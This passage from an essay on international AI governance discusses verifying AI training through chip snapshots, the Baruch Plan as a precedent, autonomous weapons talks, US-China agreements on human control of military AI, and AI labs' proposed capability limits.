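Fujimoto and Benz think AI will be harder to control. No instrument can yet establish what an AI system might do, the way the neutron detector did for a missile. Private companies lead the development, and the technology may change greatly while diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may have to begin with confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military AI research, before they can agree on limits.

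AI chips are easier to monitor than AI software. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that specialised AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's records and repeat parts of the training to check that the records were accurate. They would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. This could expose a large secret training run, but it would not catch a small run that used much better methods, or stop a government from using a permitted model against its own people. Other states would still have to punish a state that cheated, through sanctions or sabotage.

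A joint project would go further, because countries that build the most advanced AI together have less reason to race each other. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled everything from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States meant to give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first. If it succeeded, its members would have to decide who controls the AI they built, which brings back the problem of a government without rivals.

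### What governments and AI companies have proposed

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva and agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, but they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A record number of states now support binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

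A binding rule that a person must approve each attack would mean that someone could still refuse. It would not limit cyberattacks or the use of AI in arms factories. The convention also covers only armed conflict and explicitly excludes riots, so a government could still use autonomous weapons against a crowd at home.

The United States and China have made a similar promise. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without such an explanation, an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds might count as involved.

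In September the two countries had also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it does not slow the race.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek wider agreement on human control of AI. Its proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the effort but warns that it needs the United States and China.

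AI companies have also proposed limits. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on the leading labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

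OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures power only indirectly, since a model can become much better at planning or hacking through practice without predicting ordinary text any better.

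In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. They report that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But they do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They also say competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so they want labs to cooperate on limits and compete in other respects.

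An agreement among companies to limit AI would not bind a government that builds its own AI or orders a company to ignore the limit. If governments joined the agreement and enforced it, they could prevent the sudden lead that might make conquest possible. States would still compete with whatever AI the limit allowed, and AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to replace most soldiers and officials.
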